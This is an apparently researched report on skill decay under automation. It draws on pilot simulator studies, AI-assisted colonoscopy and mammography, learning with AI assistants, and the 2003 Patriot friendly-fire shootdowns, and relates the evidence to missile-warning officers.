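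Those are averages over very different tasks, and the rate seemed to vary with the type of task, its complexity and whether people had occasional chances to perform it. The usual test may also understate the loss that matters in an emergency. People begin relearning as soon as the second test starts, so their average over several attempts is better than their first. A warning officer may get only one attempt. In *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), Ackerman and Tatel wrote that definitive answers about how much skill people retain "remain elusive".

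Relearning a skill is usually quicker than learning it the first time. Some of the earliest researchers tested themselves, including one who learned to type over five months of daily practice and tried again 25 and 50 years later. Tatel reports that people in these early studies had lost some of their skill but regained it in less time than they had first taken to learn it. An officer who has lost a skill therefore still has an advantage over one who never learned it.

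The best figures on skill decay, from Tatel and Ackerman, cover only skills that involve physical movement. They exclude visual search, which the 1998 analysis included and which matters most for reading raw sensor data. Picking a launch out of infrared clutter is closer to visual search than to typing.

### Hands remember better than heads

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a classic experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, provided they had learned to do so thoroughly. But they had become much worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising when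 something was abnormal.

One likely reason is that steering constantly prompts the next action. A needle moves, and the pilot corrects and sees the result at once. A pilot who has forgotten a step in a procedure, however, may see nothing on the panel to show that it is due.

Extra practice also protects some skills more than others. Overlearning means continuing to practise after first getting a task right, until it takes little conscious thought. Pilots overlearn basic control of the aircraft over hundreds of hours, which is probably why it lasts. Mengelkoch and colleagues concluded that the cognitive skills need frequent practice however well a pilot first learned them. Similarly, under American rules a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in clear weather, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

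### What pilots mean by raw data

Pilots use the term "raw data" for flying by basic instruments without computed guidance. On an ordinary approach, a computer called the flight director calculates how to steer and shows the result as bars on the display, which the pilot or autopilot follows. On a raw-data approach, the pilot turns the flight director off, reads height, speed, heading and distance from the correct path on separate instruments, and decides what corrections to make.

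*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes an accident in which the crew had good instruments but lacked the skill to land using raw data. They were flying an Airbus A321 by hand towards East Midlands airport in England, with the flight director on, but had not selected the mode for landing. The flight director therefore gave no prompt to descend, and the aircraft ended up slightly too high. The crew noticed, switched the flight director off and continued on raw data. There was room to correct the error, but the pilot could not hold a steady path or speed, and the tail struck the runway. Investigators found the pilot's manual flying inadequate.

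Raw data in aviation is more processed than an infrared image and closer to a warning officer's separate sensor indications. An altimeter, for example, gives a height in feet, and nobody has to work out what it has detected. Flying on raw data therefore tests whether people can combine simple readings without a computer's summary, and pilots are by far the best-studied group who have to do this.

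### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from U.S. airlines in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. Each pilot spent about five hours flying into and out of Memphis, an airport most of them did not know. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

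The first test measured hand-eye skill. The pilots flew with the autopilot on, then by hand with the flight director, then by hand on raw data. All 16 had learned raw-data flying early in their careers, but only two still practised it at least sometimes. Even so, they strayed off course on only one of 48 assigned legs while arriving on raw data, and two of the 16 left the correct glide path on the approach. Speed was harder to control, especially after an abandoned landing, when pilots flying by hand missed up to 12 of 32 assigned speeds. Casner and colleagues judged the skills rusty but largely intact.

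The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons and a paper chart, a skill none of them had kept up. All but one could still tune the equipment, and all but one reached the first beacon. But four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The pilots knew how to work the radios but lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of this, rely on it, and update it.

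The last test comes closest to a warning officer's problem. The researchers secretly turned off the system that warns of faulty instruments, then made the instruments fail.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned height |
| Pilot's heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
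| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong. In the first two cases, a correct instrument was available elsewhere in the cockpit, yet about a third of the pilots did not visibly check it. All five who did not check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who checked. In the airspeed case, one blocked system fed every airspeed display, so comparing them could not show the right speed. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the problem.

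Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). The researchers think that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep using their cognitive skills, while those who let their minds drift gradually lose them. That is plausible, but the wandering and the errors were recorded in the same sessions. Some pilots may just have been less attentive that day, which would make their errors weak evidence about lasting skill.

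The experiment also lacked earlier scores for these pilots, so it did not measure decline directly. Some of them may never have been good at sorting out conflicting instruments, since three of the 16 did not report considerable early training in it. The comparison between manual and cognitive skills is inexact, because missing a speed by ten knots and missing a turning point by three miles are different kinds of error. Still, the pattern matches what Mengelkoch and colleagues found by training pilots and testing them before and after a break.

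### Last month's practice

If skills fade through disuse, pilots who have practised recently should fly better than those who have not, whatever their total experience. Ebbatson tested this with 66 pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. They had to approach a runway through cloud and a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Examiners rated 22 percent of the pilots tolerable but notably weak.

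The number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the past month moderately predicted how well they flew, while total flying hours did not. The strongest correlation, 0.44, was with steady airspeed on the approach, and it accounts for about a fifth of the variation between pilots on that measure. Ebbatson compared recent practice with more than 70 measures of performance and found 12 significant correlations, when chance alone would have produced three or four. Years spent in older, less automated aircraft affected how pilots moved the controls but not how accurately they kept to the flight path. The results later appeared in a journal as *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience* (2010).

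The direction of cause is uncertain, because pilots can often choose whether to switch the autopilot off, and those who fly well by hand may do it more. Several told Ebbatson that they were in a "catch 22", because practising manual flying risked straying outside the airline's limits, while not practising meant losing the skill.

Haslbeck and Hoermann largely avoided this problem in *Flying the Needles* (2016). An airline's rostering department picked 126 pilots at random, and their practice differed mainly because of their schedules. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) report in *Stirring the Pot*, a later analysis of the same flights, that short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings each in the previous month and long-haul pilots only two to four. All the pilots flew a ten-minute raw-data approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct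 path, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did.

Age is an unlikely explanation, because both groups included captains and first officers, and the long-haul first officers were on average younger than the short-haul captains. The difference in aircraft is harder to rule out. The long-haul pilots flew an Airbus A340 and the short-haul pilots an A320, which weighs less than a quarter as much. Airbus designs the two to handle alike, but the experiment could not separate the effect of the aircraft from that of practice.

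In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) compared the two extremes and found that 7 of 27 long-haul captains went outside the limits for keeping a licence, against 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. This result and Casner's finding that hand-flying skills survive are both consistent with a skill that loses precision long before it fails, because the two teams applied different standards. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck's team measured small deviations and used the stricter licensing limit.

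Pilots' opinions of their own skills are less useful as evidence. In Ebbatson's sample, 77 percent thought automation had weakened their flying, and Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a trade-press article on a 2025 survey, describes skills fading even among experienced instructors. But an earlier study by Gillen, which the German team cites, found that pilots rated their skills higher than their simulator performance justified. People can be right that a skill is fading and still underestimate how much it has faded.

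### Using the answer is not practice

Pilots' skills fade even though most pilots still fly every week, because supervising a computer exercises only part of the skill. Casner and colleagues thought that even steering by hand with the flight director probably did too little to keep instrument scanning sharp, because the pilot follows the computer's steering cues instead of working out what to do.

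*Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018), an Iowa State University thesis, tested this with flight planning, which involves no steering. Students learned to calculate heading, speed, distance and fuel with a pilot's circular slide rule until they scored full marks on a practice test. They then did five sessions, two weeks apart. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last. In the middle three, one group kept working by hand, another used a computer version, and a third alternated between the two.

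| Group | Students | Correct in first session | Correct eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand throughout | 18 | 70% | 50% |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% |
| Computer in between | 16 | 77% | 37% |

The computer group's score fell by 40 percentage points, twice as much as the score of the group working by hand. Only the computer group found the final session harder work than the first. These students had seen the same kinds of problem every two weeks, but getting the answers from a computer had not kept up their ability to calculate them.

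The experiment did not include a group that did nothing for eight weeks, so it cannot show whether using the computer was any better than a complete break. The difference between the two main groups was only just significant (p = 0.045). Even the students who kept working by hand got worse, mostly in the first two weeks. They had stopped training as soon as they got everything right, and nobody told them afterwards whether their answers were correct. An experienced pilot's skills would probably last longer.

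Volz and Dorneich also interviewed six pilots, who named calculation and estimation as the planning skills most at risk. The pilots were happy to leave exact calculation to a computer, but they used rough estimates to tell when its answer "does not look right". They thought they could do this because they had done the sums themselves. Officers made a similar judgement in June 1980, when they saw that the missile counts followed no sensible pattern. If the pilots are right, an officer who has never worked out an attack picture from separate reports may be slower to notice an implausible one.

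*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study funded by the Federal Aviation Administration, compared eight current airline pilots with eight who had been on a complete break for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been on one for one to two years. Each flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. The skills of gathering information, combining it and estimating seemed to fade more than planning or predicting. Knowledge of how the automated systems worked and interacted was the most fragile kind of knowledge. Pilots still remembered the terrain around Phoenix and the usual flow of traffic at Los Angeles.

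Each group had only eight pilots, split between two types of aircraft, so these results are impressions more than measurements. Time away was also not the only cause, because half of all the pilots, including current ones, had trouble programming the computer to fly a holding pattern and checking that it was right. The result is still worth taking seriously for missile warning, because interpreting a blank sensor display takes knowledge of how the system works, and that kind of knowledge seemed to fade most.

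### How far warning officers resemble pilots

All these pilots had learned to fly on raw data before they came to rely on automation. Casner and colleagues caution that their findings depend on this early mastery and might not hold for pilots whose training put less weight on basic flying. The caution applies more strongly to command-post officers who have only worked with computed displays, because they may never have learned to work with raw data. It is unclear how many officers worked at a sensor site first, but those who did would presumably relearn faster.

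Pilots also get far better feedback than missile-warning officers. A pilot flying by hand sees within seconds whether a correction was right, and those in the German study had four simulator sessions a year. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that some military tasks "may not be performed for real in anyone's career". Judging a real mass nuclear attack is one of them. Exercises partly make up for this, but they teach officers to recognise the attacks and faults that the exercise's writers thought of. Casner and colleagues may have suspected the same weakness in airline training for instrument failures. Sensor-site crews get better feedback because they track real launches and can presumably find out afterwards what many of them were.

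The skills of pilots and missile-warning officers overlap only in part. Steering, the skill pilots retain best, has no counterpart in a command post. Officers need skills closer to the cognitive ones that fade faster in pilots, such as keeping track of events, knowing what should happen next and deciding which of two conflicting readings to believe. For this reason, the pilot studies may underestimate how much officers' skills fade.

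On the other hand, comparing a full display with an empty one, as officers did in 1979 and 1980, is much easier than navigating by radio beacon, and officers should still be able to do it after years without practice. The pilots who ignored a working altimeter could presumably still read one, so they seem to have lacked the habit of checking it more than the ability to read it. They were also busy flying, whereas an officer who receives a report of a mass attack has nothing more important to do than check whether the report is true.

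None of the pilot studies tested the harder skill of telling a rocket plume from sunlight on a cloud, a kind of problem that cockpit instruments do not pose. The closest evidence comes from clinicians who read medical images with the help of AI.

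## What AI assistance does to people who read images or are still learning

Doctors who look for early cancers work much like a sensor-site crew. They search an image for a faint target among harmless features that resemble it, and software now marks suspicious places for them. Hospitals record what each doctor finds, so researchers can compare how well doctors search unaided before and after they get used to the software.

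The doctor still sees the whole image, with the software's marks on top, and so keeps getting some practice at reading it, whereas a missile-warning officer in a command post who receives only a fused count gets no practice at reading the raw data.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths called polyps while slowly withdrawing it. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

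Four Polish centres installed polyp-detecting AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and the date of each examination then determined whether the AI was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. It excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to the system. All 19 doctors were experts, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each and an average of almost 28 years' experience.

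Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred. The rate fell at all four centres. The odds of finding an adenoma, adjusted for patients' age and sex, were 31 percent lower than before.

The finding attracted a lot of attention because there was little other evidence of clinicians losing skill after exposure to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this only in this study.

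### Was it the AI?

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise the main objections. The two groups of patients differed, nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and the secondary measures did not significantly decline.

The patients in the second period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Adenomas are more common in men and in older people, so the change in sex would tend to raise the share of patients with adenomas and the change in age would tend to lower it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but for age they only split patients into two groups at 60. They also did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients. The mix of patients may also have changed in unrecorded ways. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people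 from their waiting lists. Their diagnostic examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

The missing times matter because a doctor who withdraws the camera faster sees less of the bowel wall. If the doctors hurried in the second period, they would have found fewer adenomas without having lost any ability.

The objection about secondary measures is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The change was not statistically significant, but this measure varies so much between patients that a real change is harder to establish. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, but doctors found only about 90 in the two periods together, so the study could have missed a sizeable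 change. If the loss was real, it may have affected mainly the smaller and less obvious growths.

The paper's figures give two more reasons for doubt. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, so five people account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. An unusually good three months followed by an ordinary three months could also produce much the same figures. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the centres that started with the highest rates.

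The second reason is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations with the AI on, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. In randomised trials, this kind of AI raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials overestimated the benefit, because the doctors in them had already come to depend on the AI and did worse than usual without it. The Polish figures are compatible with either explanation.

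Budzyń and colleagues had listed most of these weaknesses themselves. In their reply to letters in the journal, they described the study as designed "to generate hypotheses rather than to provide definitive conclusions" and called for rigorous trials. One letter, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), offered a more benign interpretation, that doctors with a reliable detector may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. The letter writers considered this shift dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

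Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have been searching less carefully rather than losing the ability to search. They were still doing almost half of their examinations unaided, and three months is a short time for an expert to forget much. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on such a system become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when polyp-detecting AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. Doctors who have only stopped looking hard can start again at once, without the retraining that a lost skill requires.

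### Taking the AI away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors perform after AI assistance is withdrawn. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 colonoscopies. Before the trial, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

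| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, they performed almost exactly as they had at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. They seem to have neither learned from the AI nor lost skill by using it. But by the last phase they had, on average, about 17 months more practice than in the first, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

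The result for the experienced doctors is firmer. Their odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, with a margin of error from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. The Polish estimate of 31 percent lower is outside that range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in this group, although the two studies counted different things. But the AI had never improved these doctors' results, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it. If so, removing it would have had little effect on them.

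Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Polish study, think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The effect might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed doctors for three years at a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms, so aided and unaided work went on side by side, as in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues report that unaided detection did not decline. But the doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could have hidden a small harm.

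### Radiologists

Most studies of radiologists measure what they do while the AI is on. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a test with 60 mammograms in which the AI gave a false all-clear in 14 cases. On such cases, radiologists working without AI had 32 percent higher sensitivity than those working with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes eye-tracking results, apparently from the same study. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers using it fixed their gaze on points in the image slightly less often than unassisted readers did (0.44 versus 0.47 times a second).

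These radiologists could see the raw image but still missed cancers that their unassisted colleagues found. This is automation bias, which can affect people whose skills are intact. A warning officer would make the equivalent error by not looking closely at a faint track because the fused assessment was "no attack".

However, trainees do not always follow AI. *Upskilling or deskilling* (2025) had eight radiology residents score disease severity on 150 chest X-rays, with and without AI. The AI reduced their errors and brought their scores closer together, but they resisted its mistakes when those were large enough.

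Few researchers have tested radiologists after taking the AI away. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* did so with 980 chest scans, but it included only three senior radiologists, too few to show what the profession would lose.

### The generation that never did the work by hand

All the Polish doctors had learned to find polyps long before they had AI. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that this kind of advantage would not last. Most of the people supervising automated plants at the time had once run them by hand, and the new systems depended on their skills. Later generations of operators would supervise the same machinery without that experience.

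Missile warning has probably reached that stage, since few of the people now on duty can have started before the Buckley station began merging satellite data in 2001.

Medical educators call this problem "never-skilling". Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, distinguish it from "mis-skilling", in which a trainee acquires a flawed ability that passes for a real one. For mis-skilling, they cite an experiment in which medical students saw misleading AI explanations. The students' diagnoses were less accurate than with no explanation, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right.

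In medical imaging, never-skilling is still mostly a prediction. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for people who perform ultrasound scans, warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never be able to recognise when it is wrong, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that profession. The controlled experiments on never-skilling come from programming and schoolwork.

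### Learning a new tool with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio to learn it. Trio is a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

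The group with the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. They were also not significantly faster, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, described the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. Experience in a field evidently does not guarantee that someone will learn a new system while a machine does the work.

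The largest gap was in debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), the part of the quiz most like a warning officer's task of catching a machine's mistake. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. They suggest, plausibly, that the gap arose because programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

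Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the assisted group by how they had used the AI.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
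| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The last three groups learned far more than the first three, and one of those three was almost as quick as the people who delegated everything. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been better or keener learners to begin with.

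### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger online experiments with 1,222 participants. People solved a series of problems, and about half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Anyone could skip a problem without penalty.

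| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The second experiment gives the most reliable figure for fractions. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved very few of the practice problems, but weak participants with an assistant could pass that check by copying its answers. The second experiment removed this flaw by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was then too small to distinguish from chance.

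In that experiment, 61 percent of the people with an assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. People who had the assistant but did not use it solved 89 percent, while people who were never offered one solved 77 percent. Leaving the assistant unused cannot have taught the non-users anything extra, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start, even though the groups had scored about the same on the short, easy test beforehand. Such differences may also explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

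People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so at least part of what Liu and colleagues measured must be missed practice and reduced willingness to make an effort. They also tested people only immediately afterwards. Participants received the same pay regardless of how well they did, whereas an officer who sees a report of an attack has a strong reason to persist.

### When assistance helps people learn

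Other experiments produced mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) sorts them by how well each can establish cause. The most useful is a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, because it randomised the type of assistance instead of letting students choose. Compared with students who never had AI, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did even better during practice, and the trial detected no drop in their exam results.

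Some learners benefited from AI assistance. In Contractor and Reyes's study of 211 people, those given an assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others when tested without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. But Barcaui found that students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

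Fan thinks the results depend on whether people do the thinking themselves. They learn when they attempt the work and the AI explains or corrects it, but learn little when the AI does it for them. Fan calls this explanation a strong candidate that nobody has yet established, because researchers have randomised the kind of assistance but not how much thinking people do.

### What a new officer stands to lose

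Evidence that AI makes experts lose an existing skill is weak. One disputed study found a decline, and the two others found none. There is better evidence that people search less carefully while a machine is helping them, although the evidence on radiologists comes from a small set of test images. The evidence that people learn less when a machine supplies the answers is strongest, because it comes from randomised experiments on several kinds of task. But those experiments lasted from minutes to a few months, and none involved military crews or sensor data.

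A new command-post officer is therefore most at risk of never learning the skill. If the display shows only a fused count, the officer is much like the programmers who had the assistant write everything, and cannot choose the better approach of asking why. Training could teach what the display leaves out. A short lesson would cover the comparison that officers made in 1980, but learning to tell a launch from sunlit cloud presumably takes many examples and someone to identify each one.

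New sensor-site crews are better placed, because they still work with tracks and see real launches. However, the new filtering software is meant to hide most false tracks from them. Experienced operators find those tracks a nuisance, but beginners could learn from them what a false alarm looks like, much as the programmers without an assistant learned from their own errors.

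## Air-defence crews who trusted or misread their displays

Air-defence crews, like missile-warning officers, decide from sensor tracks whether they are seeing an attack, often in a minute or less. They also fire weapons, so their worst mistakes kill people and lead to public inquiries. In one of the two best-documented cases, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 after their software falsely indicated incoming missiles. In the other, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988 after crew members misreported what it was doing, even though the ship's computers had tracked it correctly.

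### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), one officer identifies the tracks and decides whether to fire, and an assistant launches the missile. The console shows friendly tracks in green, unknown tracks in amber and hostile tracks in red. The crew therefore starts from the software's classification of a track rather than from a radar echo.

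John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, and after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic operation.

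### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery's crew. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the crew believed their own battery was the target.

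The software had classified the track by its flight path and a few other characteristics. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew looked for other evidence, but most of it was unavailable. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer with a code. The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that gave its crew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio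 through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado.

The crew could also have waited. The board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. Waiting had helped the Pentagon's duty officer in the Mount Hebo alarm of 1979, but the Patriot crew thought a missile was heading for them. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little training in recognising false alarms.

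Accounts differ on how long they had. The British board gives about one minute, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The board's figure is probably more reliable, because it was investigating this one incident and had statements from American witnesses, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing. Even a minute would have left little time to relay a question to headquarters and get an answer.

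### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* that batteries kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk in an F/A-18 (The Register, 2004).

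Hawley's two accounts differ on what the software got wrong. In the earlier one, the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In the later, fuller account, the track matched no real object, and the interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. If the later account is right, studying the track more closely might not have helped, because the crews needed a separate sensor to show that nothing was there.

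The officer at headquarters also misunderstood what the machine was about to do. Hawley writes that this officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. As a result, no one could use the second look. An Army board recommended a reprimand, finding that there had been enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

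### What Hawley found and what he concluded

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked Hawley's laboratory why Patriot crews had made such mistakes. Hawley's team read the inquiry papers, interviewed people at the school's base and watched crews train. The Army's board had already criticised the training as "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

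Hawley then saw similar problems in a test of new software meant to correct the faults of 2003. In 2005 and 2006, the team followed the unit that would operate the software as it prepared for the test. The unit completed the scheduled training but did not reach the required performance. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, but gives no count.

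Hawley used this evidence to argue that the problem began long before the war. Patriot's designers automated what they could and gave little thought to whether people could do the rest. Tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not include this information. Success in 1991 encouraged a culture of trusting the system without question, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. By 2003, on this account, crews were not in the habit of questioning the software and lacked the knowledge to do it well. Hawley later wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

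This is a plausible reading, but nobody tested it by giving better-trained crews the same tracks and the same amount of time. Hawley describes the explanation as broad and conceptual, not a reconstruction of what each operator did. He had warned the Army about such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper. The warning proved accurate, but it means he had his theory before he had the 2003 evidence.

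An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) supports part of the argument. It said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air "have atrophied". The Army had lost these skills over that period, but many of its officers had probably never acquired them. Hawley writes that Patriot operators seldom stay in the job long enough to become proficient, so few of the officers on duty in 2003 can have had the skills in 1991.

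The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, put more weight on equipment. It listed the poor performance of the encrypted IFF system as the first shortfall and weak links between air-defence systems as the second. The third was Patriot's largely automatic operation, along with displays and software better suited to heavy missile attacks than to this war. The board noted that Patriot's operators "were trained to trust the system's software".

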